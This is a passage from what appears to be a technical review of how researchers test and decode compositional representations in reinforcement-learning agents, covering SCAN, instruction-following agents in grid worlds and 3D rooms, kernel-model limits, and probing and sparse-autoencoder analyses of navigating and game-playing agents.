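Researchers can also test for compositionality without looking at activations, by giving a trained system new combinations of familiar parts and watching what it does. The best-known such test is SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands such as "jump twice" or "walk left after run", each paired with its one correct sequence of actions. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) used it to test recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then write out the actions. These networks weren't reinforcement-learning agents, since they learned from correct answers and never acted in a world, but their failures motivated later work on agents.

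The results depended on which commands Lake and Baroni withheld. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly, and training on a random 4% still gave about 93%. They then withheld every command that combined "jump" with other words, a test close to Evans's proposal of adding one new name to a toy language. The training set included "jump" alone and commands such as "run twice" and "walk twice", but the network was tested on commands such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% of these right. Lake and Baroni suspected that people would find this easy, and later experiments tested people on matched tasks. The best score was also low, at 20.8%, on commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training.

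The same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%. The network had been trained to turn left as part of many other commands, such as "walk left", but to jump only in response to the bare command "jump". Even the successful networks made strange errors. One could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A network with a rule for "and" would probably not fail the second command after passing the first, so a score of 90% is not good evidence of such a rule.

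Lake and Baroni also added composed "jump" commands to the training set. The network's accuracy on the remaining ones rose gradually with the number added, from 38.3% with 8 to 88.4% with 32.

*Rearranging the Familiar*, a 2018 follow-up, used a less extreme test. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), it withheld combinations such as "jump around right", whose words had all appeared in other combinations. The networks generalised considerably better, but the follow-up still concluded that they did not learn compositionally. Convolutional networks also did better than recurrent ones, though their errors were unsystematic. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports that a network performed substantially better when it processed syntax and meaning separately. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not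 necessarily test strong generalisation. The original failure is therefore stronger evidence about particular networks and training sets than about neural networks in general.

### Running the test on an agent

For an agent that follows instructions, the test has five steps:

1. Choose the parts, for example five colours and five shapes, which give 25 instructions of the form "black sphere".
2. Withhold some pairings. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives the formal conditions. No combination may occur in both training and test, but every part and every rule of combination in the test must also occur in training. If "black sphere" is a test instruction, the agent must still meet black cubes and red spheres.
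3. Train the agent on the remaining instructions until it follows them reliably.
4. Give it the withheld instructions without any further training. This is a zero-shot test.
5. Compare its score with chance and with its score on the trained pairings.

If black spheres are withheld from the training targets, they should also be absent from the rest of the training environment, because an agent that has learned to avoid them already knows what they look like.

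Beating chance is often too weak a test. With four objects in the room, an agent that picks one blindly succeeds 25% of the time. But if the three wrong objects are drawn at random from the other 24 coloured shapes, an agent that reads only the colour word will pick the right object about 77% of the time, because usually no other object has that colour. The simplest remedy is to include some wrong objects that share the target's colour and others that share its shape.

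A test of new combinations should use only parts the agent met in training, a condition that is easy to overlook. Van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni (2020), in *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in a grid world by giving one object a colour or type that the agents had never seen. This tests new parts rather than new combinations, and an agent could pass by going to whichever object it doesn't recognise. In the harder levels, an agent that had also learned to report its current target tended to avoid the familiar object, as it should have, but in most cases never reached the unfamiliar one.

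### Lifting, putting and negation

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, argued that earlier studies got poor results in large part because their inputs were abstract and simplified. They placed an agent in a simulated 3D room full of everyday objects. The agent had a first-person view and 26 actions for moving, looking and handling objects. A standard network combined the image with the instruction and learned from reward.

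In the lifting task, the agent learned to find every object but to lift only some of them. Finding an object meant approaching and looking at it, and lifting one meant holding it more than half a metre up for two seconds. The researchers then told the agent to lift 12 objects that it had only ever found, with one wrong object also in the room, and its accuracy was nearly perfect. In the putting task, the agent learned to lift all the objects but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. When tested on the other objects, it put them in the right place more than 90% of the time.

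These are real successes on new pairings of verb and noun, but the verbs make the task easier. Hill and colleagues point out that lifting an object in this world does not depend on its shape. An agent can therefore obey "lift a helicopter" by finding the helicopter, which it has practised, and then lifting it as it lifts any other object.

Negation is harder, because "find something that is not a box" requires the agent to avoid the named object instead of finding it. The agent learned to find every object by name, but learned the negated instruction for only some of them. Each room held two objects, so chance was 50%.

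| Objects with negated instructions in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on withheld negations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

When trained with six objects, the agent tended to go to the object it was supposed to avoid. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat "not a box" as a name for the other training objects. With 100 objects it was right most of the time, even though its accuracy in training was somewhat lower. As with SCAN's "jump" commands, generalisation improved when the training examples were more varied.

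Hill and colleagues then kept the logic of a task fixed and changed the surroundings. In the colour-shape task, the agent had to find an object, such as a red hat, that was placed beside a wrong object of the same colour or shape. For the putting task, they reduced the training set to three objects and tested on seven.

| Task | Setting | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on withheld combinations |
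|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-shape | 2D grid | 99% | 91% |
| Colour-shape | 3D room | 98% | 97% |
| Putting | 2D grid seen from above | 99% | 40% |
| Putting | 2D grid, view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| Putting | 3D room | 99% | 63% |

The colour-shape difference could easily be due to chance, because each condition had only five agents. The putting difference is more convincing, and most of it disappeared when the grid view moved with the agent. A centred view normally hides part of the room, which might have forced the agent to form sturdier memories. To check this, Hill and colleagues enlarged the centred view until it covered the whole room, and accuracy was about the same (64%). They concluded that the benefit comes from seeing the world from a constant position relative to oneself.

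The other factor was movement. On another version of the colour-shape task, an agent that could walk around scored 100% on withheld combinations. A classifier with almost the same network, which had to choose left or right from a single still image, scored 80%. The agent sees each object from many angles and distances, so the same set of instructions gives it far more varied examples of what "red" and "hat" look like.

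Hill and colleagues wrote that their agent "in no way exhibits complete systematicity", and the putting results support this. After training with only three objects, the agent in the 3D room failed more than a third of the tests with new ones, despite near-perfect scores in training.

### Navigating to coloured shapes

Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, used a simpler task in which agents walked to one of four objects in a room, following an instruction such as "red sphere". Five colours and five shapes gave 25 instructions. They trained agents on 20 and withheld 5, so that the training instructions paired every colour with four shapes and every shape with four colours. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the target, and lost 3 for touching a wrong object and 1 for hitting a wall.

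The three agents needed about 67,000 episodes on average to reach a mean reward of 9 on the trained instructions, and about 95,000 to reach it on the withheld ones. During the extra 28,000 episodes they practised only the trained instructions, but they continued to improve on the new pairings in the withheld ones. An experimenter who had stopped training at 67,000 episodes would have reported a weaker result from the same agents.

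Lin and colleagues next trained agents on single words before giving them two-word instructions. Given "black", the agent had to go to the black object whatever its shape, and given "cube", to the cube whatever its colour. With two-word instructions, these agents then met the criterion on trained pairings after only 600 episodes and on withheld ones after 5,500. They describe these as speed-ups of 100 times and 20 times respectively. But the single-word training took 168,000 episodes, so training took longer overall than it did with pairs from the start. The result does show that once an agent can recognise colours and shapes separately and walk to them, it learns to combine them quickly.

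The researchers also tested the agents on three-word instructions, which the agents had not seen in training. In "red cube sphere", for example, the target was a pair of red objects. The researchers divided these instructions into those that overlapped with the trained pairings and those that did not.

| Training | Reward, overlapping three-word instructions | Reward, new three-word instructions |
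|---|---|---|
| None | −29.2 | −36.5 |
| Pairs, 67,400 episodes | 2.8 | −5.1 |
| Pairs, 168,600 episodes | −8.3 | −23.2 |
| Single words, 168,000 episodes | 1.2 | −4.0 |
| Single words, then pairs | 5.5 | 5.6 |

Agents that trained longest on pairs did far worse here than agents that stopped earlier, although they had trained well beyond the point where such agents normally pass the test on withheld pairs. They also did poorly on single words, scoring −8.0 on familiar combinations. An agent that understands "red cube" by combining a representation of red with one of cube would be expected to respond to "red" alone with some success. However, the agents may have failed because a one-word instruction leaves half of their language input blank, which they had never encountered before. Either way, passing the test on pairs did not mean that the agents could use the same words in other constructions.

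### Determiners and prepositions

Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025), in *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments*, extended the task to eight determiners ("few yellow cubes", "those green cylinders") and eight prepositions ("green capsule on red cube"). For example, "few" meant two or three objects, and "those" meant several objects far from a human figure in the room. They withheld 40 of the 200 determiner instructions and 1,200 of the 6,000 preposition instructions from training. Training stopped when an agent succeeded in 80% of episodes.

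Agents that learned all eight determiners at once reached this level after 870,000 episodes, and agents that learned four first and then all eight reached it after 770,000. For prepositions the order mattered much more. Agents that began with all eight had not reached 80% after 3.5 million episodes, while agents that began with two, then moved to four and then eight, reached it after 2.18 million.

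The first test used withheld instructions that had the same form as the trained ones and differed only in the combination of words. Every agent that had finished training succeeded between 76% and 79% of the time, slightly below the 80% it had reached in training. The agents that never mastered the prepositions scored 24.8%, which is chance with four options.

The choice of wrong options weakens this result, at least for determiners. For "many red cylinders", one wrong option had the same determiner with a random colour and shape, another had the same colour and shape with a different determiner, and the third was entirely random. An agent that ignored shape and looked only for many red things would be right about nine times in ten. The withheld instructions differed from the trained ones in how they paired determiners with shapes, so they would not be new to this agent. Nothing suggests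 that the agents did ignore shape, but a wrong option with the target's determiner and colour but a different shape would have shown whether they did.

The second test was out of distribution. It combined determiners and prepositions in longer instructions, such as "a red cube above many black cubes", with 160,000 possible combinations. The test was not zero-shot, because an agent that had learned the prepositions first trained for another 100,000 episodes in the new setting. It then achieved a perfect reward in 53% of test episodes. The agent can't have memorised the 120,000 training instructions one by one, because it had fewer episodes than instructions. But the 53% shows how quickly the agent adapted, not whether it could follow a new kind of instruction at first sight.

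Newer work on software agents makes the same distinction. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns harnesses, the programs through which such an agent receives information and acts. It separates tests on withheld combinations of known harness settings from tests on real systems outside the known range.

### Agents with no instructions

The agents above all receive their goals in words. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents from images and reward alone. Each agent learned to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, in a series of small mazes. Most then trained again with a different goal. The 108 agents later ran through mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 coloured shapes. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that was never a goal in training.

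These mazes have no correct choice because the agents receive no instruction about which object to reach, but the agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young fitted a score to each object for each agent, leaving out some pairs of objects. In about 90% of the left-out pairs, the agent more often reached the object with the higher score. Shape generally mattered more than colour.

A simple model accounted for much of this pattern. It scores each object by adding a value for its colour to a value for its shape. Suppose an agent trained on red crosses values crosses at 2, red at 1, and both blue and rings at 0. A blue cross then scores 2 and a red ring scores 1, so the model predicts that the agent will reach the cross first in about 73% of the runs in which it reaches either. Brown and Young also tried a version with extra values for particular pairs of features, and it predicted the choices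 less well. But that version left out the part of the original model that let training on one feature change the value of others, so the comparison doesn't show that pairs of features are unimportant.

Although each agent trained on only one kind of goal at a time, it responded to new objects roughly as if it valued each feature separately. This is different from having the goal "red cross", which neither a blue cross nor a red ring would satisfy. Brown and Young trained only one copy of each agent and used a single type of network, to which they attribute the preference for shape.

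### Success by adding up similarities

A system can succeed on a new combination simply because it resembles the old ones. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked out how far this can go. They studied kernel models, which are simplified stand-ins for neural networks that respond to a new input according to its similarity to the training inputs. They assumed that this similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share. For an input with parts z₁ and z₂, they proved that the model's response has the form

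f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

where the last term is a value for the particular pair. This term lets the model memorise anything in training. For a pair that was absent from training the term drops out, so the model can only add a value for each part.

With more than two parts, the model can also use any smaller combinations that appeared in training. Such a model is enough for the colour-shape task. Suppose the agent gives an object one point if its colour matches the colour word and one point if its shape matches the shape word. For "red cube", a red cube gets 2 points, a red ball or a blue cube gets 1, and a blue ball gets 0. The agent can do this without having met "red cube" in training, because it has met the word "red" with red things and the word "cube" with cubes.

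Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their results can always be described as interpolation between training examples, and they decline to argue about it. A more useful response is to choose tasks that can't be solved by adding up values learned for parts of the input. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, a model learns that A is equivalent to B and B to C, then has to judge whether A is equivalent to C. Their kernel models can't do this, no matter how well they learn the training pairs.

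Negation seems to be another such task. An agent that adds up similarities learns from "find a box" to associate the word "box" with boxes. If it has never met "not" together with "box", nothing cancels this association, and it will go to the box. Hill and colleagues' agent did this after training on six negated objects. Its 78% accuracy after training on 100 is therefore harder to explain by addition than its success at lifting. However, the proof assumes that the similarities between inputs are fixed, and a deep network can change them as it learns.

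### Instructions that arrive already divided

In both studies by Lin and colleagues, the agent received the instruction as separate lists of numbers, one for the colour, one for the shape and so on, each with a 1 for the relevant word and 0s elsewhere. The agent therefore had to learn what each part of "red sphere" looks like, but not that the phrase has two parts. Hill and colleagues' agent read the instruction as a string of words, which gave it only slightly less help.

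One control is to change the encoder, the component that turns the instruction into numbers. Lin, Azaman and colleagues compared four encoders, including BERT, a language model trained on text alone; CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions; and a "vanilla" encoder that learned along with the agent.

| Encoder | Episodes to criterion, trained pairings | Episodes to criterion, withheld pairings |
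|---|---|---|
| Separate lists | 67,400 | 94,800 |
| Vanilla | 116,200 | 185,900 |
| BERT | 109,000 | not reached by 200,000 |
| CLIP | 56,200 | 72,600 |

CLIP's codes for the 25 instructions were neatly arranged by colour along one axis and by shape along another, whereas BERT's overlapped. The agents with BERT learned the trained pairings slightly faster than those with the vanilla encoder but did not reach the criterion on the withheld pairings, where their mean reward was 8.5. So the form of the instruction strongly affects performance on this test, and success is partly due to the encoder.

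Another of Hill and colleagues' experiments removed language as a stricter control. An agent faced a grid with four objects of one kind and four of another, and had to discover which kind earned a reward. They trained it on half of the colour-shape combinations and tested it on the other half, which had not appeared in training even as unrewarded objects. In episodes where its first pick was right, the agent did well above chance on the new combinations, and with enough training it came close to an agent that was given the target's name. The agent therefore didn't need language to succeed, but the task doesn't require it to represent colours and shapes as separate parts either, because after one rewarded pick it only has to look for more objects like that one.

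### Small sets of withheld combinations

Hill and colleagues' colour-shape test withheld four of 100 combinations, pairing two colours (red and green) with two shapes (hat and ice lolly). The first study by Lin and colleagues withheld five of 25. Running thousands of test episodes gives a precise score for those few combinations but doesn't add any new ones. With two objects to choose from, an agent that gave a fixed, arbitrary response to each of four new instructions would have about a 6% chance of getting all four right.

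Training several agents makes this kind of luck unlikely, since they would all have to be lucky, but it doesn't help if the withheld combinations happen to be easy, because every agent faces the same ones. Researchers can control for that by repeating the experiment with different combinations withheld, or by withholding many more. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides its tasks at random into two sets of 81, trains on one and tests on both. The determiner and preposition tests, which withhold 40 and 1,200 instructions, also depend less on luck than the test on five colour-shape pairs.

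Withholding more combinations makes the test harder, because the agent sees each part in fewer settings. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that more training images alone did not help image-recognition networks, but a greater variety of combinations did. A result from an agent trained on 80% of the combinations may not hold for one trained on 20%. Researchers also need to check that the withheld combinations are new, since an audit of work on invented codes showed that most of the "held-out" pairs were not.

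There is no agreed standard for these tests. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes current practice as running agents in many unseen environments and counting the successes.

### Why the internal format remains open

Even a test with all these controls would measure only what the agent does. Two agents could reach every withheld red cube, one by forming a representation of "red cube" from its parts and the other by scoring each object separately for redness and cubeness. The second agent has reusable parts but might never combine them into a representation of its goal. A third might make the same choices while dividing the world into parts that have no English names.

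A compositional format does not guarantee success either. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that a model can fail on new combinations even when its inputs separate the parts perfectly and a sum would solve the task. The model may partly memorise the training examples, or rely on a feature that happened to predict the answer in training. However, the image-recognition networks that generalised well had strongly linear features, with different attributes along perpendicular directions, much like code A. This is a reason to expect similar features in agents that pass these tests, but confirming it requires examining their activations.

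## Decoding what navigating agents represent

Researchers usually examine an agent's activations by training a probe on them. Probing suits navigating agents because, in a simulated maze or house, researchers know where the agent, its goal and the walls are at every step and can check whether the activations carry that information. The activations often do, but only some studies address whether the information comes in reusable parts.

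### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent's memory contains the distance to its goal. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the agent's weights.
2. Run the agent for many episodes, saving its activations h and the true distance y at each step.
3. Put each whole episode into either a training set or a test set. Consecutive steps are nearly identical, so splitting an episode would put almost the same states in both sets.
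4. Choose weights w and a constant b so that the prediction ŷ = w·h + b has the smallest squared error on the training set.
5. Score the probe on the test set.

For a quantity such as distance, the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average distance. A score of 1 means that every prediction is right, and 0 means that the probe does no better than guessing the average every time. For a category, such as whether there is a wall ahead, the score is the percentage of correct answers.

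A probe can score well for uninteresting reasons, so the researcher also needs controls. One is to train the same probe on the agent's raw input. If the agent has a sensor that measures the distance to the goal, its activations will probably carry the distance whether or not it has learned anything. Only a higher score on the activations than on the raw input shows that the network has computed or remembered something.

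Another control is an untrained copy of the network with random weights. A recurrent network mixes each observation into its memory even before training, so a probe can often recover recent observations from an untrained network. The effect of training is the difference between the probe's scores on the trained and untrained networks.

The researcher should also train a probe on shuffled labels, so that each pattern of activations is paired with the distance from some other step. With 128 activations, a linear probe can usually fit any yes-or-no labelling of 129 patterns, so a perfect score on the training set may mean nothing. On the test set, however, a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance. A stricter version gives each location a fixed, arbitrary label, which shows how much the probe can achieve by memorising locations.

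### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained blind agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. At each step, the agent received the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses it had never visited. Agents without memory almost always failed, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

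Position and heading are part of this agent's input, so decoding them from its memory would show little. Wijmans and colleagues looked for collisions instead, because the agent had no sensor for them. A linear probe on the memory identified with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and a probe restricted to 10 of the 3,072 activations reached 96%. They compare these results with the 50% expected from random guessing. If collisions are rare, always answering "no collision" would score above 50% and would be a fairer baseline.

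The collision result is informative because a single observation doesn't reveal a collision. The network has to compare the agent's current position with its previous one and detect that a forward move covered less distance than usual.

Wijmans and colleagues also decoded detailed floor plans showing free space from the memory. The agent's own route accounts for part of such a plan, since any floor it has crossed must be free. Another experiment gives better evidence that the memory is useful for navigation. The researchers let one agent travel from a start to a target, then copied its memory into a second agent. The second agent made the same journey, or the reverse one, far better than it could without the copied memory. It typically took shortcuts instead of repeating the first agent's detours, which suggests that the memory had kept only what mattered for reaching the target.

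Wijmans and colleagues use "map" to mean any spatial representation that enables behaviour such as taking shortcuts. Such a map need not have a separate part for each wall or room. A decoder can turn the agent's memory into a floor plan even if every square of the plan depends on the whole pattern of activations. To show that the memory is compositional in the way a map is, though not in the way a sentence is, a researcher would need to find, for example, that the same change in the memory adds a wall in the same place whatever else the house contains.

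### Matching activations to paths

In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) studied an agent that could see only the nine squares around it in a 10-by-10 maze. Each time it reached the goal, it went back to the start but kept its memory, so it could take a shorter route on the next attempt. They trained the agent's network with an evolutionary procedure that tested mutated copies on new mazes and favoured those with the shortest final path. On 10,000 unseen mazes, the agent reached the goal 96% of the time.

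Jin and Jia compared the agent's memory with the whole path it took, instead of probing for one variable at a time. They converted each path into a blurred image of 21 by 21 pixels, so that similar paths had similar images. They then applied canonical correlation analysis to the 128 activations in the agent's memory and the 441 pixels. This method finds a weighted sum of each set such that the two sums are as highly correlated as possible, then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The correlations were 0.8 to 0.9 or higher for the first five to ten pairs.

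This method needs controls even more than an ordinary probe does, because it fits weights to both the activations and the pixels. With 128 activations and 441 pixels, it can find a perfect correlation in pure noise if there are fewer than about 570 examples. Jin and Jia had thousands of paths, but they fed the network fixed sequences of observations and kept only the runs in which its actions matched the correct path. This selection removes noise but also ties the activations to the path before the comparison begins.

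The paper's text reports correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 for random networks. But it also plots a baseline in which part of the memory is constrained to produce particular actions and the rest is random. This baseline has strong correlations in the first few pairs and weak ones from the fourth onwards. A path is a series of actions, so any memory that determines the actions will correlate with the path to some extent. The evidence that the trained agent represents more than its next action therefore comes mainly from the later pairs, where the agent's correlations stay high.

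Jin and Jia also tested whether the highly correlated dimensions affect behaviour. In a normal run, the agent usually took about 250 steps to settle on a route.

| Change to the agent's memory | Typical steps to settle on a route |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| Replace it with the memory from the best route | 50 |
| Do the same, but randomise the less correlated dimensions | 50 |
| Do the same, but randomise the highly correlated dimensions | 250 |

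The last result is a return to the agent's normal speed of 250 steps, not the collapse in performance that Jin and Jia describe. Randomising those dimensions only removed the head start that the transplant had provided. The experiment shows that these dimensions carry information about a good route and that the agent can use it, but not that the agent gets lost without them.

In this test, the agent received a whole route, which might have no parts that could be used in another route. Jin and Jia found a more promising sign when they plotted the activations, which often formed a ring. Position around the ring matched the direction of travel, and the inner and outer bands sometimes matched the distance to the goal. If direction and distance are separate factors, a probe trained to read direction near the goal should also work far from it, but a plot of the ring can't show whether it does.

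### Foraging agents

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes agents that had to survive in a much larger world, a 96-by-96 grid with predators, water and scattered patches of food. The food ran out as the agent ate it and grew back slowly. Whenever an agent died, it started again in a new world. The agents were standard recurrent networks that also had to predict their own position relative to the starting point. Any code for position in these agents is therefore not a product of reward alone.

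The researchers trained a recurrent decoder on the agents' activations. The decoder could reconstruct where an agent had been and predict where the agent would be at least 50 to 100 steps later. They see this as a strong indicator of planning, since nothing in training required the agents to plan.

At least part of this result has simpler explanations. An agent's future position depends heavily on its current position, which these agents learned to track. An agent that always followed the same rule, such as heading for the nearest known patch, would also move predictably without forming a plan. A useful control would be to train the same decoder on only the agent's current position and recent movements. If adding the rest of the agent's memory improved the predictions, that would be better evidence of a plan, but it would not show that the plan had separate steps the agent could rearrange.

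Simmons-Edler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices of which patch to revisit. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had found more food. To choose this way, an agent has to keep track of which history belongs to which patch. Its memory must differ between the case where patch A was rich and patch B poor and the case where A was poor and B rich, as in role-filler binding.

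However, the model describes the agent's choices, not its activations. The memory might contain an entry for each patch that stores location and yield separately, or it might be a map with one attractiveness value for each place, updated after every visit. Both would produce the same preferences, but only the first would have reusable parts for location and yield.

### Verbs and colours in a robot's commands

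Commands make it easier to look for parts in a representation, because researchers can change one word at a time. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, trained simulated robots to follow commands such as "push left red pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes gave 180 commands, of which the robots practised 60. They earned a reward for carrying out the command and an internal curiosity reward for actions whose results gave them new information. By the end of training, they succeeded on 85.1% of trials with the 120 commands they had not practised.

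The researchers then averaged the activations that represent the command over the five shapes. They reduced these averages to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. At the end of training, the verbs formed the same arrangement for every colour. Halfway through, this arrangement was partly broken, particularly for "touch the top", "push left" and "push right".

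A repeated arrangement is what one would expect if the representation of a command is the sum of a part for the verb and a part for the colour. In that case, the difference between "watch" and "push left" is the same for red objects as for blue ones:

h(watch, red) − h(push left, red) = h(watch, blue) − h(push left, blue)

Bernardi and colleagues' parallelism score measures this property. Tinker and colleagues judged it from plots, which is less precise, and averaging over shapes would hide any irregularity that affected only some shapes.

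A more serious objection is that the network may simply have copied the command, which already consists of a verb, a colour and a shape. Another robot experiment suggests otherwise. The researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, so that the robot had to be near the green pole when told "watch magenta pillar", and had to watch the magenta pillar when told "be near green pole". Midway through training, one robot they examined represented "watch magenta pillar" alongside the other "watch" commands, but by the end it represented that command close to the "be near" commands. The activations therefore reflected what the robot had to do, not just the words of the command.

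These two commands are much like idioms, and they were hard to learn. The robots' average success rate was 51% on the swapped commands and 74% on commands they had not practised. For nine of the ten robots, performance on the swapped commands rose, fell and rose again, as one would expect if a general rule for combining words had temporarily overridden what the robots had memorised.

Vocabulary size had a large effect. In each case, the robots practised a third of the possible commands.

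| Verbs | Colours | Shapes | Possible commands | Success on unpractised commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 180 | 85.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 | 29% |

Robots with the small vocabulary did as well as the others on the commands they had practised. Tinker and colleagues conclude that generalisation depends heavily on the scale of the vocabulary. But robots with the larger vocabulary also practised each word in more combinations. On average, each verb appeared in 10 of their 60 practised commands, compared with 4 of 16 for the small vocabulary. An experiment that kept the number of combinations per word constant would show whether vocabulary size itself matters.

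Practising many related tasks should help for a geometric reason. Suppose the last layer of a network only has to output an object's colour. Either of the two codes for coloured cubes and balls described earlier, A or B, would work. If the layer must also output the object's shape, code B no longer works, because shape can't be read from it linearly. Training then has to move the code towards something more like code A, which passes the test of cross-condition generalisation. Bernardi and colleagues' digit network fits this explanation, since the only groupings that passed the test were the two it had been trained to output. Each further task that depends on the same variables should rule out more of the tangled codes.

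The 85.1% figure may also be somewhat inflated. Whenever a robot achieved any goal, even the wrong one, it received a sentence describing what it had done, so it may have seen some of the 120 unpractised sentences as feedback, although never as commands.

### Features for shapes and buckets

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the parts of an agent's internal representations without using a probe. The agent played a game of putting nine objects into four buckets according to one of two hidden rules. After each move, it learned only whether the game had accepted the move.

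| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent learned first from examples of successful moves and then from reward. It typically tried a move that fitted one rule and, if the game rejected the move, switched to the other rule.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activations. This network represents each activation pattern with a few active features from a large set, and is trained to reconstruct the pattern from them. The researchers then matched features to concepts. For the concept "triangle", for example, they selected the features that were active mostly when the agent chose a triangle, and measured how often at least one of them was active when it did. This rate, averaged over a range of selection thresholds, was 82% for shapes and 100% for buckets.

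The result for buckets is less impressive than it looks. Each feature selected at the 80% threshold was a reliable sign of its bucket, but when at least one of a bucket's selected features was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time, because the features' errors occurred on different moves. The researchers had also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's actions, which would encourage it to form features for buckets. Even without that training, the activations that produce the choice of bucket must carry information about it.

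In one episode, the agent tried to put a triangle in bucket 2, and the features for "triangle" and "bucket 2" were active together. After the game rejected the move, the agent put a triangle in bucket 3, and the features for "triangle" and "bucket 3" were active. The agent seems to reuse the same "triangle" feature and combine it with features for different buckets.

However, Tan and colleagues selected a group of features for each concept, and the features in a group need not work in the same way. Suppose one feature is active only when the agent puts a triangle in bucket 2, and another only when it puts a triangle in bucket 3. Whenever either is active, the agent is placing a triangle, so both belong to the triangle group, and each also belongs to the group for its bucket. The groups would then activate exactly as they did in the episode, even though the two moves shared no feature.

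At least some of the features seem to represent specific combinations of shape, bucket and circumstance rather than reusable parts. One was active when the agent put circles in bucket 1 at the start of an episode, and another when it successfully put squares in bucket 2. A better test of reuse would be to choose a single triangle feature using only episodes under rule 1, then check whether it is also active for triangles under rule 2.

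### Logical formulas for single neurons

Another method uses a logical formula to describe what each unit responds to. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) introduced it for networks that process images and text. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) adapted it to agents that play blackjack or land a simulated spacecraft.

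The spacecraft's continuous measurements, such as height and sideways speed, were each divided into four ranges. Together with the two sensors for leg contact, this gave 26 basic concepts. A search then combined up to five of them with "and", "or" and "not" to find the formula that best matched the states in which a neuron was active. The match was measured by Jaccard similarity, the number of states where the formula is true and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

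One neuron matched the formula "left leg down and right leg down" with a similarity of 0.984. Another matched a longer formula, which included great height, high sideways speed and several other conditions, with a similarity of 0.999. In the blackjack agent, one neuron matched hands worth 17 to 21 with a similarity of 0.92, and its activity favoured not drawing another card.

High scores like these need a control. A formula that is always true scores 0.95 for a neuron that is active in 95% of states. There are also about 12 million ways to fill five places from 26 concepts, before counting the choices of "and", "or" and "not". The search examines only a fraction of them, but it could still find good matches for neurons that have learned nothing. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how often it finds such matches.

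Even if the formula matched the neuron's activity perfectly, the neuron's representation wouldn't be compositional, because its activity is a single number with no parts corresponding to the formula's. The neuron for "left leg down and right leg down" is like the node labelled "A&B" in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. To find a compositional representation, a researcher would have to look for separate patterns for the two legs that the network combines to represent this conjunction and also uses elsewhere.

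Jiang, Huang and Zuo also moved the spacecraft from the right of the landing pad to the left. A neuron that responded to the spacecraft being on the right switched off, and the agent fired a different engine. This confirms that the neuron tracks position. But moving the spacecraft changes the input to the whole network, so the neuron may not have caused the change of engine.

Formulas matched neurons steadily less well as networks got wider, although the wider networks performed equally well. This was partly why the researchers chose a small network for their main analysis. They suggest that wider networks spread the same knowledge over more neurons. If so, a method that examines one neuron at a time would miss parts that correspond to directions in activation space, as it would if code A were rotated.

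### When decoding and behaviour disagree

A probe can fail to find information that an agent's behaviour suggests it has. In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) used reward to train a "teacher" to steer a robot towards objects, giving it the exact positions of the goal and the obstacles. They then trained a "student" to produce the same internal activations from a camera image and an instruction. The last layers of the teacher's network turned these activations into wheel speeds. In the room where it had trained, the student reached its goal in 90.4% of episodes, compared with 97.7% for the teacher.

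Linear probes were trained on about 53,500 states, with whole episodes kept together. They predicted the goal's distance and coordinates with an R² of 1.000 from the teacher's activations and close to 0 from the student's. Yet the teacher's last layers produced the same steering direction from both sets of activations in 84.3% of states.

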